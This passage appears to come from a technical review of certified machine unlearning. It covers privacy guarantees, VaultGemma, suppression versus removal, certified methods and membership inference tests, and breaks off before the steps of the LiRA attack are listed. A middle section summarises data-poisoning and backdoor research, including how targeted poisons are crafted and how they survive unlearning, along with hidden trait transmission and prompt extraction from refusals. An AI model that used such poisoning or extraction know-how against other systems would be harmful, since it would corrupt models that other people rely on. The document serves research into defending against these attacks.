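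Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, explain the gap. Privacy has to hide every record, whatever the other records are, whereas unlearning has to hide only what was removed and may reveal what remains. They illustrate this with the median, the middle value of a list. For a list of ages between 0 and 100, the worst case is that about half the people are newborn and the rest are 100. One more record can then move the median by 50 years, and the noise added for privacy has to be large enough to hide that change. If the retained ages nearest the median are only 0.1 years from it, one more record moves it by at most 0.05 years, and unlearning needs only enough noise to hide that. For well-behaved (convex) problems, Sekhari and colleagues prove that an algorithm designed for unlearning can delete more records than private training allows before accuracy suffers.

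Privacy for one record also weakens quickly when a request covers several. Removing the records one at a time multiplies the limit by e^ε at each step, so for k records it becomes e^(kε). In general, an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record gives

(kε, k × e^(kε) × δ)

for a group of k. *How to DP-fy ML* works through a case where each user contributes at most 20 examples, ε is 2 and δ is 10⁻²⁴. For a whole user, ε is 40 and δ has grown to about 0.000005. The woman with 100 photographs would need ε = 0.01 per picture to have ε = 1 for all of them. A certificate of unlearning for forget sets of up to m records already includes the group, so its ε should not be compared directly with an ε for single records.

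### What counts as one record in VaultGemma

What the guarantee means therefore depends on the unit it protects. That unit might be a photograph, a person or, in *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026), a single link in a network. Google, for example, trained its language model VaultGemma, which has a billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each *sequence* of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

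For text that appears in a single sequence, this is a fairly strong guarantee. An attacker trying to tell whether the model was trained with that sequence included or blanked out can have a true positive rate of at most 7.4% at a false positive rate of 1%. *How to DP-fy ML* regards blanking out a sequence as essentially equivalent to removing it. The value of δ is less reassuring. The 13 trillion tokens of training data would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is close to 1/n, where n is the number of sequences, rather than far below it. This is probably not a serious weakness, because the training adds Gaussian noise, and the privacy protection it gives weakens gradually instead of failing all at once.

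The guarantee applies to a single sequence, but a document can appear in several. The developers repeated documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and they count repeated sequences as separate units. They also packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. For a short document that appears in two sequences, the group formula gives ε = 4, and the limit at 1% false positives rises from 7.4% to 55%. With seven sequences, ε is 14 and δ is about 0.0009, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing. A person who wrote many documents has even less protection. If she asked Google to remove everything she had written, the published guarantee would not by itself show that leaving the model unchanged was enough.

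The developers also tested directly for memorised text by giving the model 50-token openings from about a million training samples. It never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, whereas earlier Gemma models, trained without privacy, all reproduced some. But the privacy reduced the model's performance. VaultGemma scored 11% on a set of trivia questions, against 40% for a non-private model of similar size, and its developers compare its general usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

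Many developers apply private training only when they fine-tune an existing model. The VaultGemma paper points out that the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. The base model may have memorised personal details from its original training, and no choice of ε during fine-tuning removes them.

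## Does an empty forget region imply removal, or removal an empty region?

Neither implies the other, and in some cases no model can satisfy both. Take the woman who withdrew 100 photographs from a collection of ten million, and suppose the company draws the forget region so widely that it also takes in strangers who look like her. A generator retrained without her photographs would still put some of its pictures in that region, say 2%. Her own records hardly affect this figure. They make up one in 100,000 of the training pictures, so if all of them lie in the region and the original generator has learned its training data accurately, the mixture formula that Block and colleagues use puts its rate at

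0.99999 × 2% + 0.00001 × 100% ≈ 2.001%

Removing her records should lower the rate by a thousandth of a percentage point. Suppression should lower it to zero.

### How an empty region can rule out a certificate

By post-processing, the certificate's inequalities also hold for pictures drawn from the two models. The lower inequality then reads

P(reference picture is in the region) ≤ e^ε × P(updated picture is in the region) + δ

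For a perfectly suppressed generator, this becomes 0.02 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ. The term with ε is zero however large ε is, so δ must be at least 0.02. That is 2,000 times the common choice of 10⁻⁵ and 200,000 times 10⁻⁷, the appropriate value for a dataset of this size.

An observer who draws more pictures can tell the models apart almost every time. If about 2% of each reference model's pictures fall in the region, the chance that 200 pictures include at least one from it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The suppressed generator never produces one. The guarantee also covers this test, by post-processing, so δ would have to be at least 0.98, and a certificate with that δ guarantees almost nothing.

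The conflict can arise even if the rate is not exactly zero. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the updated generator must draw such faces at least 2%/e, or 0.74%, of the time, so a generator that draws them 0.01% of the time also fails. In the ContinualFlow experiment with handwritten digits, odd digits made up 0.05% of the suppressed generator's output and 0.50% of the retrained one's. This tenfold gap requires an ε of at least 2.3. In a batch of 1,000 digits, the retrained generator would produce no odd ones 0.7% of the time and the suppressed one 61% of the time, which raises the minimum ε to 4.5, provided that other training runs would give the same rates.

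Suppression can even help an attacker recover what it hides. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses a model's refusals to reconstruct the prompts it was meant to forget.

A filter is the clearest case of suppression without removal, because it does not change the weights that the forget set helped to shape. It may also need the forbidden material. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so its developer has probably trained it on pictures of him. Likewise, an operator who wants to block somebody's private details may have to keep them on file.

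A developer might aim to match the reference model's outputs instead of emptying the forget region. That is closer to removal but still falls short, because post-processing carries a guarantee of similarity from weights to outputs, but not from outputs to weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that when models were trained to match the outputs of an "oracle" without the unwanted ability, the ability remained latent and an adversary could recover it. It disappeared after distillation, which trains another model to imitate the first one's outputs.

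### Why a certified generator can still draw her

Now suppose the company does have a certificate, with ε = 1 and a negligible δ. The two inequalities confine the updated generator's rate to

2% / e ≤ rate ≤ 2% × e

or between about 0.74% and 5.4%. Of 100 million pictures, at least 740,000 would lie in the region. A stronger certificate only ties the generator more closely to the reference rate. With ε = 0.1 the range is 1.8% to 2.2%, and exact removal gives 2%.

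This range applies to the average over many runs of the procedure, and the rates of individual models are usually more constrained. If every reference model has a rate between 1.5% and 2.5%, the certified procedure produces a model outside those limits with probability at most δ. The full range is possible only if reference models differ greatly from one another. For example, if 2% of them always drew such faces and the rest never did, up to 5.4% of certified models could always draw them.

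Bogen and colleagues give the example of a deleted phone number, which a model can still produce because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Suppose a retrained model gets the first six digits right, since everyone in the town shares them, and writes the last four at random. It would produce the deleted number once in 10,000 attempts. A certified model with ε = 1 would produce it between once in about 27,000 attempts and once in about 3,700. This leak is mild, because nothing shows whose number it is. Bogen and colleagues also describe a more serious leak, in which a user types in a person's address and demographic details and the model infers her health from what it learned about similar people. Deleting her records can't prevent this, because the inference doesn't depend on them.

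CommonCanvas, an image generator that learned to draw Mickey Mouse from people's own snapshots, is in effect a reference model for the removal of unlicensed pictures of him. If it drew him in 60% of its responses to his name, a certified model with ε = 1 would have to do so in at least 22%. To get a lower rate, the developer would have to enlarge the forget set, and Bogen and colleagues see no obvious place to stop. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman would still leave pictures of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything connected with comic books, spiders, red and blue, or the human form would probably work, but it would also remove a lot of material that people wanted to keep.

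*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports experiments in which each claim held without the other. The researchers manipulated 1% of a model's training data to make it misbehave. Retraining without 80% of the manipulated records removed those records exactly, but the misbehaviour remained because the other 20% were enough to cause it. A method called selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks the weights that matter most to the records it is given, removed the effect of one type of attack when given only 10% of the manipulated records. That is a success if the aim is to repair the model, but the developer could not claim to have removed the other 90%.

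### Influence outside the region

The comparison so far has been between rates inside the region, but a forget set may have its main effect outside it. Yoon and colleagues define a *derived capability* as an ability that a model plausibly gained from the forget set and that extends beyond the examples in it. For example, a developer might train a model without permission on another company's reasoning traces, the step-by-step solutions that a language model writes out, and the model might gain mathematical skill from them.

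Suppose a model refuses every problem in the traces, and so has an empty forget region, but still solves 55 of 100 new problems, while models retrained without the traces solve about 20. The updated model would almost always solve more than 40 of the 100, and the retrained models almost never would, so no useful certificate can hold. Removal would require the score to fall to about 20, even if the developer wanted to keep the skill. If the retrained models also solved 55, removal would not require any loss of skill, and suppressing the skill would move the model further from them. Yoon and colleagues therefore want models tested on new problems that require the same ability, with a retrained model as the comparison.

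Traces can have a large effect on such scores. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a small Llama model solved 57.7% of a set of school mathematics problems after training on a stronger model's traces, and 5.2% after training on the final answers alone. The gap probably overstates what the traces taught it, because training on final answers alone may also make a model less likely to work through a problem.

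Records can affect behaviour with no visible connection to them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model with an unusual preference for owls wrote lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists came to favour owls too. A forget region drawn around number lists would contain nothing about owls. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that the traits they tested were simple and that the mechanism is unclear.

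The effect also seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in models whose weights are public. It appeared when they trained small add-on matrices (a common shortcut called LoRA) but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. With the same system prompt in training and testing, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers to questions such as which animal it liked best, compared with 8.9% before training. With no system prompt in the test, the figure was 12.9%. Such influence may therefore be uncommon, but a tester who leaves out the system prompt used in training could easily miss it.

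### Experiments with poisoned records

Data poisoning is a direct test of influence outside the region, because an attacker designs poisoned records to change how the model treats *other* inputs. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on partly poisoned data. They then gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the original training computation. For the image experiments, they poisoned 750 to 1,250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

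One attack lowers the model's accuracy on everything. The attacker first finds bad weights, then alters the chosen pictures until the gradients of the whole training set cancel out at those weights. Training then tends to settle near them. Pawelczyk and colleagues do not limit the size of the alterations and concede that this may be unrealistic. The table gives accuracy on test pictures. The SCRUB method trains the model to imitate the original model on the retained data and to differ from it on the forget set.

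| Model | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last three layers | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Last three layers retrained from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Whole model retrained without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

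With 1,250 poisoned pictures, further training on the clean data regained about 17 of the 20 lost percentage points. The researchers write that SCRUB fails completely against this attack, but by their own figures it regained more than 14 points. The two methods that changed only the last layers made the model worse, and gradient ascent reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing among ten classes.

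A model can recover its general accuracy and still be poisoned. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants the model to mislabel one particular picture, such as calling a certain truck a frog. He slightly alters several hundred training pictures of frogs so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the model to call the truck a frog. Each altered picture still looks like a frog and has the right label. Further training on clean data typically left the effect of this attack in place while the model's general accuracy stayed high. Gradient ascent removed some of the effect but lowered the model's accuracy by well over 10 percentage points. The attack worked on only about 30% of the 100 target pictures, so only those can show whether unlearning succeeded.

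Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised an attack with no significant effect on accuracy. They added random noise to some training pictures and kept a copy of it. After training, they took the clean version of each picture and calculated the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to the pixels. They then measured how far it pointed along the noise ξ:

I = (g · ξ) / (σ × ‖g‖)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise had not influenced the model, the values of I would follow a standard bell curve centred at zero. For 750 poisoned pictures, their average was 0.35 away from zero before unlearning and still 0.23 away after further training with noise added to each step. Chance alone would typically shift an average of 750 values by only about 0.04, so the poisoned pictures clearly still influenced the model. No forget region drawn around outputs would have caught this.

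The researchers suggest that poison moves the weights further than ordinary records do, and in a direction along which training on clean data hardly moves them. They found both patterns in simple linear models. This could explain why further training failed against the targeted attack, but it does not explain why the same training worked so well against the general one.

Unlearning has done better in other experiments. In *MUBox* (2025), most methods neutralised a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model give a chosen answer) in a CIFAR-10 classifier, but several failed when the attacker had instead mislabelled training pictures. Pawelczyk and colleagues also note that SSD had succeeded against simpler poisons in earlier studies but failed against theirs. Success against one attack is therefore weak evidence of success against another. Poisoned records are an extreme case because they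 are designed to change how the model handles other inputs, but the residual knowledge that Hsu and colleagues measured came from ordinary photographs.

### When the two claims nearly coincide

The claims come close when the forget set was the region's only source. The reference model then almost never produces anything in the region. If its rate is one in a billion, a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ limits the updated model's rate to

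2.7 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.001%

Removal now implies suppression, although the limit still allows about 1,000 forbidden pictures in 100 million. Nearly all of those come from δ, so a certificate supports a strong claim about outputs only if δ is very small. In practice, an empty region no longer conflicts with removal, because an observer would need around a billion pictures to notice the difference.

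The full names of TOFU's invented authors nearly fit this case. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) makes the general point that a forget set has a substantial effect of its own only if it contains information the retain set lacks.

Even then, an empty region doesn't show that the records have lost their influence. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence that a training record i can have:

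*Self-influence:* P(model trained with i gets i right) − P(model trained without i gets i right)

*Cross-influence on record j:* P(model trained with i gets j right) − P(model trained without i gets j right)

"Right" here means matching the label in the training data. A picture of a cat mislabelled "chair" has high self-influence, because a model is unlikely to call it a chair unless it trained on that picture. If such a record has little cross-influence, removing it changes little beyond the model's answer on that record, and a region drawn around the record covers most of its effect. If its cross-influence is high, removing it also changes the model's answers on other records, and suppression is designed to leave those answers unchanged.

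Suppose the woman is a potter, and the collection's only pictures of her, 100 photographs, are also its only good pictures of a rare type of kiln. A generator that no longer draws her may still draw that kiln better than any generator retrained without the photographs would, and a test that checks only for her face will not detect this difference.

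## How are certified methods built, and what do they cost?

A certified method must make the unlearned model hard to distinguish from the reference model. Most do this with random noise. The average of a list of numbers is a simple example of how this works and how quickly the noise can grow too large.

### Removing values from an average

Suppose the "model" is the mean of 1,000 values between 0 and 1, and one person withdraws her value. Removing it shifts the mean by at most 0.001. If the company publishes the mean with some Gaussian noise added, an observer can hardly tell whether her value went into it. A standard formula for the noise is

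σ = (Δ / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where Δ is the largest possible shift and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is 9.7 times Δ, or about 0.01. A mean of 0.62 might then come out as 0.61 or 0.63, which is still useful. If 100 people withdraw, the mean can shift by 0.1 and σ has to be about 1. The published figure could easily be −0.5 or 1.8, and nobody would learn anything from it.

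The company can do better by correcting the mean first. It multiplies the old mean by 1,000, subtracts the 100 withdrawn values and divides by 900. The result is exactly the mean of the retained values, so no noise is needed. But the correction requires the withdrawn values, the exact old mean and the number of values, none of which the company needs if it only adds noise.

For most models the correction is approximate and requires the retained data. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the general method, which is to estimate the retrained model, prove that the estimate lies within some distance Δ of it, and add noise in proportion to Δ.

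A network needs this noise on every weight. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) bounds the average distance between the noisy result and the ideal weights by √(e² + σ²d), where e is the error left by the correction and d is the number of weights. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula above makes σ about 4.8 times the error it must hide. With a billion weights, the total noise is then about 150,000 times as large as that error.

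### Confining each record to one part of the model

Bourtoule and colleagues avoid noise with SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The company divides its ten million pictures into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate sub-model on each. The sub-models vote on how to classify a new picture. A deleted picture has influenced only one sub-model, so the company retrains only that one, which takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining them all. It can reduce the work further by dividing each shard into slices, adding them to the training one at a time and storing the weights before each addition. Retraining then starts from the weights stored just before the deleted picture's slice was added.

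This method removes data exactly, with ε and δ both zero. According to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), it works for any model that learns in small steps, whatever the shape of the loss function.

The saving depends on where the deleted records are. If the woman's 100 photographs are scattered at random over 20 shards, they will affect 19.9 of them on average, and the company will have to retrain nearly everything. If it had kept each person's pictures in a single shard, it would have to retrain only one sub-model. Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the number of shards grows, especially on complex tasks, and that beyond a certain number of requests the scheme is no faster than ordinary retraining. Every answer also requires running all the sub-models, which would take a lot of computation for a large generator.

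A company with a single model can also remove records exactly by going back to weights it saved before the first deleted record appeared and repeating the training from there without the deleted records. If 100 photographs to be deleted are spread at random through one pass over the data, the first appears on average after about 1% of the training, so the company has to repeat about 99% of it.

### Jumping to where retraining would end

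For some simple models, such as logistic regression, the loss is *convex*: plotted against the weights, it forms a single bowl, and training ends at the bottom. Removing some records moves the bottom a little, which leaves the old weights on the slope of the new bowl. Newton's method estimates where the new bottom is:

new weights = old weights − H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the retain set, and H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope changes in each direction. If the loss is exactly quadratic, one Newton step reaches the minimum. The mean minimises a quadratic loss, the sum of squared distances to the values, so a Newton step reproduces the correction above. For other losses some error remains, but it is at most proportional to the square of the distance between the old and the retrained weights, so it is small when the deletion changes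 the weights little.

Guo and colleagues and Sekhari and colleagues both take one such step and use noise to hide the remaining error. Guo and colleagues put the noise into the original training, as described earlier, while Sekhari and colleagues add it to the weights after the step. Heinzler and colleagues restate the error that the second method has to hide as at most

m²L²M / (2n²λ³)

for m deletions from a dataset with n retained records. L limits the length of each record's gradient, M limits how fast the curvature changes, and λ is the smallest curvature the bowl can have. Twice as many deletions need four times the noise, and a bowl ten times as flat needs a thousand times as much. Developers often guarantee some curvature by adding a penalty on large weights, but the penalty that gives the most accurate predictions is often small.

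Their 2026 result replaces λ, which has to hold for every possible dataset, with the curvature of the loss on the retained data. This is valid because the unlearned model and the reference model share the same retained data, so both can use the same amount of noise. If the curvature is twice λ, an eighth of the noise is enough for the same certificate. The same idea also gives a smaller bound on how far the mean can shift. If the 900 retained values average 0.5, the average of the 100 withdrawn values can't differ from that by more than 0.5, so the largest shift is 0.05 instead of 0.1.

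Heinzler and colleagues tested this on logistic regression with images of handwritten digits, compressed to 15 to 50 features. When the penalty was small, the worst-case noise reduced the classifier to nearly random guessing, while the smaller noise left it almost as accurate as a retrained one. This improvement requires access to the whole retain set. They leave open how to compute the necessary curvature efficiently for large models.

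#### When there are as many weights as records

Guo and colleagues assumed many more records than weights. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, studied convex models in which the number of records, n, and the number of weights, p, grow together. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error is at most about 1/√n after one Newton step and 1/n after two. The noise that hides this error changes the model's predictions by roughly √p/ε times the error. With 10,000 records, 10,000 weights and ε = 1, the predictions change by up to about 1 after one step (100 × 0.01) and 0.01 after two (100 × 0.0001).

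They prove that two steps are enough to remove any fixed number of records. They also conclude that one step is not enough to remove even a single record, but this depends on whether the bound for one step is as tight as possible, which their simulations support but they have not proved. If the number of deletions grows with the dataset, say as n^0.2 for n records, the method needs three steps. Their certificate is slightly weaker than usual, because it may fail on a small share of possible datasets.

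Complete retraining by Newton's method took 4 to 20 steps in experiments, so stopping after one or two steps saves about 50% to 90% of the computation. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* finds that a stricter ε or δ adds few passes through the retained data, because the number of passes depends only logarithmically on both. It depends mainly on the share of data removed and the strength of the penalty on large weights.

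#### Newton steps in deep networks

A deep network's loss can curve downward in some directions, so a Newton step may increase it. The Hessian is also too large to store, with 10¹⁸ entries for a billion weights. Zhang, Dong and colleagues therefore add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, cap the length of the weight vector at C, and estimate the step from random samples of the data. Their method was more than ten times faster than retraining on three image classifiers, the largest of which was ResNet-18, a standard network.

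Their own figures cast doubt on how much the step contributes. On a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0 to 10,000 lowered the proven bound on the error from about 35,000 to 44, while the measured distance to the retrained model stayed at about 26. A very large λ shrinks the Newton step to almost nothing, and the bound then approaches 2C, the greatest possible distance between two weight vectors of length at most C.

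With a bound of 44, the noise formula for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ requires a standard deviation of about 210 on every weight. The whole weight vector has a length of only about 22, so this much noise would destroy the network. But the certified network scored 83.0 on new pictures, the same as the original, so the actual noise must have been much smaller, and the ε it supports must be much larger. Zhang, Dong and colleagues describe their certification budget as relatively loose. They chose the constants that describe the loss by hand, because nobody can compute them for such a network, and they acknowledge that this makes the certified level imprecise.

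A later method comes closer to the accuracy of retraining but takes longer to run. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares methods when the deleted records are not a random sample of the data. On ResNet-18, the paper's own method differed from retraining by 4.1 points in F1 score, a measure of accuracy, and took 355 seconds. The method of Zhang, Dong and colleagues differed by 11.2 points and took 105 seconds. The method of Guo and colleagues gave a result only on a small network for handwritten digits, not on either of the two convolutional networks.

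### Continuing to train

A company can also start from the old weights and train further on the retain set, a method called Descent-to-Delete. In a convex bowl with enough curvature, each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the bottom. If each step removes 10%, then 44 steps leave less than 1% of the original distance, and a little noise hides the rest.

The time unlearning takes depends on how far the deletion moves the minimum of the training loss. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, show that removing a single record very unlike the rest can take longer than retraining. They propose a training method that limits how far such records can pull the model.

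Deep networks have no single bottom to which every run returns, so two runs that differ in a few records can drift further and further apart. *Rewind-to-Delete* reduces this drift by going back to an earlier point in the training. The developer saves the weights at some step, returns to them after a deletion request, completes the remaining steps on the retain set and adds noise at the end. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extend the method from full gradients to the random batches that developers actually use. When each step keeps the weights within a fixed region, the distance from the retrained model is at most

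2ηGm(T − K) / n for a convex loss
2Gm((1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K) / (nL) in general

where T is the total number of training steps and K the number repeated. η is the learning rate, G the largest possible gradient and L a limit on how fast the gradient changes.

For example, a developer might train a model for 1,000 steps on ten million records, with η = 0.01 and G = L = 1, and then need to delete 100 of the records. If the developer restarts from the weights saved after step 100 and repeats the other 900 steps, the bound is 0.00002 for a convex loss and 0.26 in general. If training takes 10,000 steps and the developer again skips only the first 100, the convex bound stays the same, but the general bound rises to about 2 × 10³⁸.

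With random batches, the proof requires 1/δ times as much noise. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, even the convex example then needs noise of about 10 on every weight. Mu and Klabjan give no experiments, and a model treated in this way might be much closer to the retrained one than their proof guarantees.

*Langevin* methods add noise at every step of both the original training and unlearning. After enough steps, the weights follow a long-run distribution that depends on the data but no longer on the starting point. Once the developer removes a record, further steps on the retain set move the weights towards the distribution for that set. The developer has to know how fast the gradient can change in order to choose the noise, and the theory requires further conditions on the loss or on the long-run distribution. According to Koloskova and colleagues, these requirements limit the methods mainly to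 problems such as logistic regression.

#### Clipped and noisy fine-tuning

Koloskova and colleagues remove these conditions by enforcing the limits that other methods have to assume. They first shrink the old weight vector to a maximum length C₀. At each step they compute the gradient on the retain set, shorten it to a maximum length C₁ if necessary, update the weights and add Gaussian noise. The certificate holds after fewer than 100 such steps. Because of the post-processing rule, the developer can then fine-tune on the retain set without noise.

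The proof works for any loss function because it relies only on the two models starting at most 2C₀ apart and receiving the same kind of noise, which gradually hides their starting points. Because the noise is spread over many steps, each step needs much less than if it were all added at once.

They tested the method on two networks, one of about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and one of about 20,000 weights for CIFAR-10. In each test they removed a random tenth of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table gives the number of passes through the data needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second column of figures is for adding all the noise at once and then fine-tuning.

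| Accuracy | Retraining | All noise at once | Clipped noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The method needs 44% fewer passes than retraining to reach 40% accuracy, but only 23% fewer to reach 50%, which is still low for CIFAR-10. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that full retraining may be the best choice for a developer with enough computing power.

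They suggest that the noise leaves useful information from the old model in place, because accuracy falls almost to zero during the noisy steps but recovers quickly afterwards. Their theorem limits how much can survive. It applies however the company trained the old model, because the proof uses only the cap on the starting weights. The certificate therefore also limits how much the results can differ between starting from the old model and starting from random weights. If the procedure reaches 40% accuracy within 10 passes almost every time from the old model, it must do so at least 37% of the time from random weights. Some of the saving may come from the noisy steps, if they prepare any network well for training. The comparison can't show whether they do, because the retraining baseline leaves out those steps.

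A further test used a ResNet-18 already trained on public images, froze it and trained only a new three-layer "head" on top. The certificate covers the whole model as long as the frozen part was not trained on any of the forget set. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, while retraining took 34. A privately trained head never got above 20%, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50, because private training has to mask in advance the effect of removing any group as large as the forget set.

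### Can a looser certificate give a better model?

Retraining discards everything the model learned from the forget set. One might expect that allowing a small ε would let the developer keep some of the accuracy those records provided. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, show that for well-behaved convex problems it hardly does. The lowest achievable error, beyond that of the ideal model, is roughly

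1/n + (m/n)² × e^(−2ε/(d+2))

for m deletions from n records and a model with d weights. Retraining gives the same expression without the exponential factor. For a model with 1,000 weights and ε = 1, that factor is 0.998, so the weaker guarantee brings almost no gain in accuracy. Allowing a δ above zero doesn't help either. At ordinary values of ε, a certificate can therefore save computing time but can't make the model noticeably more accurate than retraining would. Regehr and colleagues also corrected a mistake in the accuracy analysis of Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues. The corrected method has about the same error as retraining and is faster by only a logarithmic factor.

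Private training does much worse by this measure. Ignoring constants, its second term is about (d/ε)² times as large as retraining's, or a million times in this example.

Certified unlearning can be more accurate than retraining only when ε is well above the number of weights, and a certificate with so large an ε means little. The algorithm that achieves this accuracy nearly always returns a model close to the *original* one, which was trained on the forget set. To satisfy the inequalities, it must also, on rare occasions, return a model from a wide region around the retrained one, even when nobody has requested a deletion. These rare cases make it possible that any given result arose without the forget set, and a guarantee with so large an ε requires only that possibility.

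### When only the forget set is available

Several common methods, including plain gradient ascent, use only the trained model and the records to be forgotten, which is convenient for a developer who no longer has the training data. In October 2026, Radić and colleagues proved that such "forget-only" unlearning cannot in general be both certified and useful.

Their simplest example is a program that learns a threshold. Its training data are numbers labelled "negative" or "positive", and it returns the smallest number labelled "positive". Suppose the numbers labelled "positive" are 10 and 20 in one dataset, and 10 and 90 in another. Training returns 10 in both cases. If someone withdraws the 10, retraining would give 20 for the first dataset and 90 for the second. But the unlearning algorithm receives the same model, 10, and the same forget set, 10, in both cases, and these inputs don't determine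 which answer is right.

It could answer 20 half the time and 90 half the time, but then it would be badly wrong for either dataset. Suppose the algorithm is useful, meaning that it returns a correct model unchanged at least 99% of the time when there is no deletion request. For the first dataset, the reference then differs from 20 at most 1% of the time, so with a negligible δ the unlearned result can differ from 20 at most e^ε × 1% of the time. For the second, it can differ from 90 at most that often. Every result differs from at least one of the two numbers, so the two limits must add up to at least 100%. This means e^ε is at least 50 and ε is at least 3.9. If the algorithm must return the correct model 99.99% of the time, ε must be at least 8.5.

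The same problem affects the median and some linear classifiers. For one of these classifiers, the hard-margin support vector machine, the two retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart. No finite ε then covers all datasets with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, even when only one record is removed.

The mean is different because the developer can compute the new one from the old mean, the number of values and the withdrawn values. The difference is whether training discards information that a later deletion will need. Radić and colleagues calculate how much information a model must keep. If the ordinary threshold carries 10 bits of information about its dataset, then supporting the removal of up to 100 records takes about 1,000 bits, less an allowance for approximate answers. A single threshold cannot hold that much, so the developer must also store something else, such as the next positive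 numbers in line.

The theorem would not apply to a model that contained a full copy of its training data. Large networks do memorise some of their training data, but it is an open question whether an algorithm could use that memorised data to certify unlearning. The theorem also concerns guarantees that hold for every dataset and every request, so a forget-only method may still come close to retraining in a particular case. But a developer who has only the model and the forget set would need further argument to show that it did.

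This matters most for language models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) notes that certified algorithms typically need more than gradients from the forget set, whereas most practical methods for large models rely on those gradients. Some also sample the retained data, but usually only in an amount about equal to the forget set.

### How large a model can anyone certify?

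Certified methods differ in how they are built and what they require. One approach, private training, provides a certificate in advance. Its largest clear example is Google's VaultGemma, which has a billion weights. VaultGemma's guarantee covers single sequences of text, not everything a person wrote.

Methods that act after a deletion request have reached much smaller models. Of the networks described above, the largest with a full certificate at ε = 1 and every weight trained on the private data had about 20,000 weights. The largest network for Newton-type methods has been ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, but the certificate of Zhang, Dong and colleagues depends on constants chosen by hand. Koloskova and colleagues expect very large models to remain difficult because the total noise grows with the number of weights.

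*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (July 2026) states flatly that exact and certified guarantees do not transfer to language models in which all the weights are trained. The published results support this for certificates based on noise added after a deletion request. The paper instead offers a test for choosing between unlearning methods, which it distinguishes from a formal certificate of deletion.

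The statement is too sweeping for exact removal, because retraining is exact at any model size and the obstacle is its cost. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) is about "state-exact" deletion in language models with billions of weights, which are far too large for the noise-based methods.

Exact removal is already practical when the records entered only during fine-tuning. The developer can go back to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning without them. Researchers make the retrained models for TOFU this way, including versions of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1. If the records were also in the base model's training data, their influence on the base model remains.

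## What can a membership inference check show?

Very few large models come with a certificate, so a developer who claims to have removed records usually has to offer a test as evidence. The most common test is membership inference, in which a tester examines a model and guesses whether a given record was in its training data. If the developer has really removed a photograph, the tester should be no more likely to guess that it was in the training data than to guess the same of a photograph the developer never had.

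The simplest version of the check guesses that records with a low loss were in the training data, because training lowers the loss on those records. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. The guesses were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the tester should be surest, only 48% of the guesses were right. Some pictures are easy, and a good classifier labels them confidently whether or not it was trained on them.

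### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), works out what is normal for each record. To test one photograph, the tester takes four steps:

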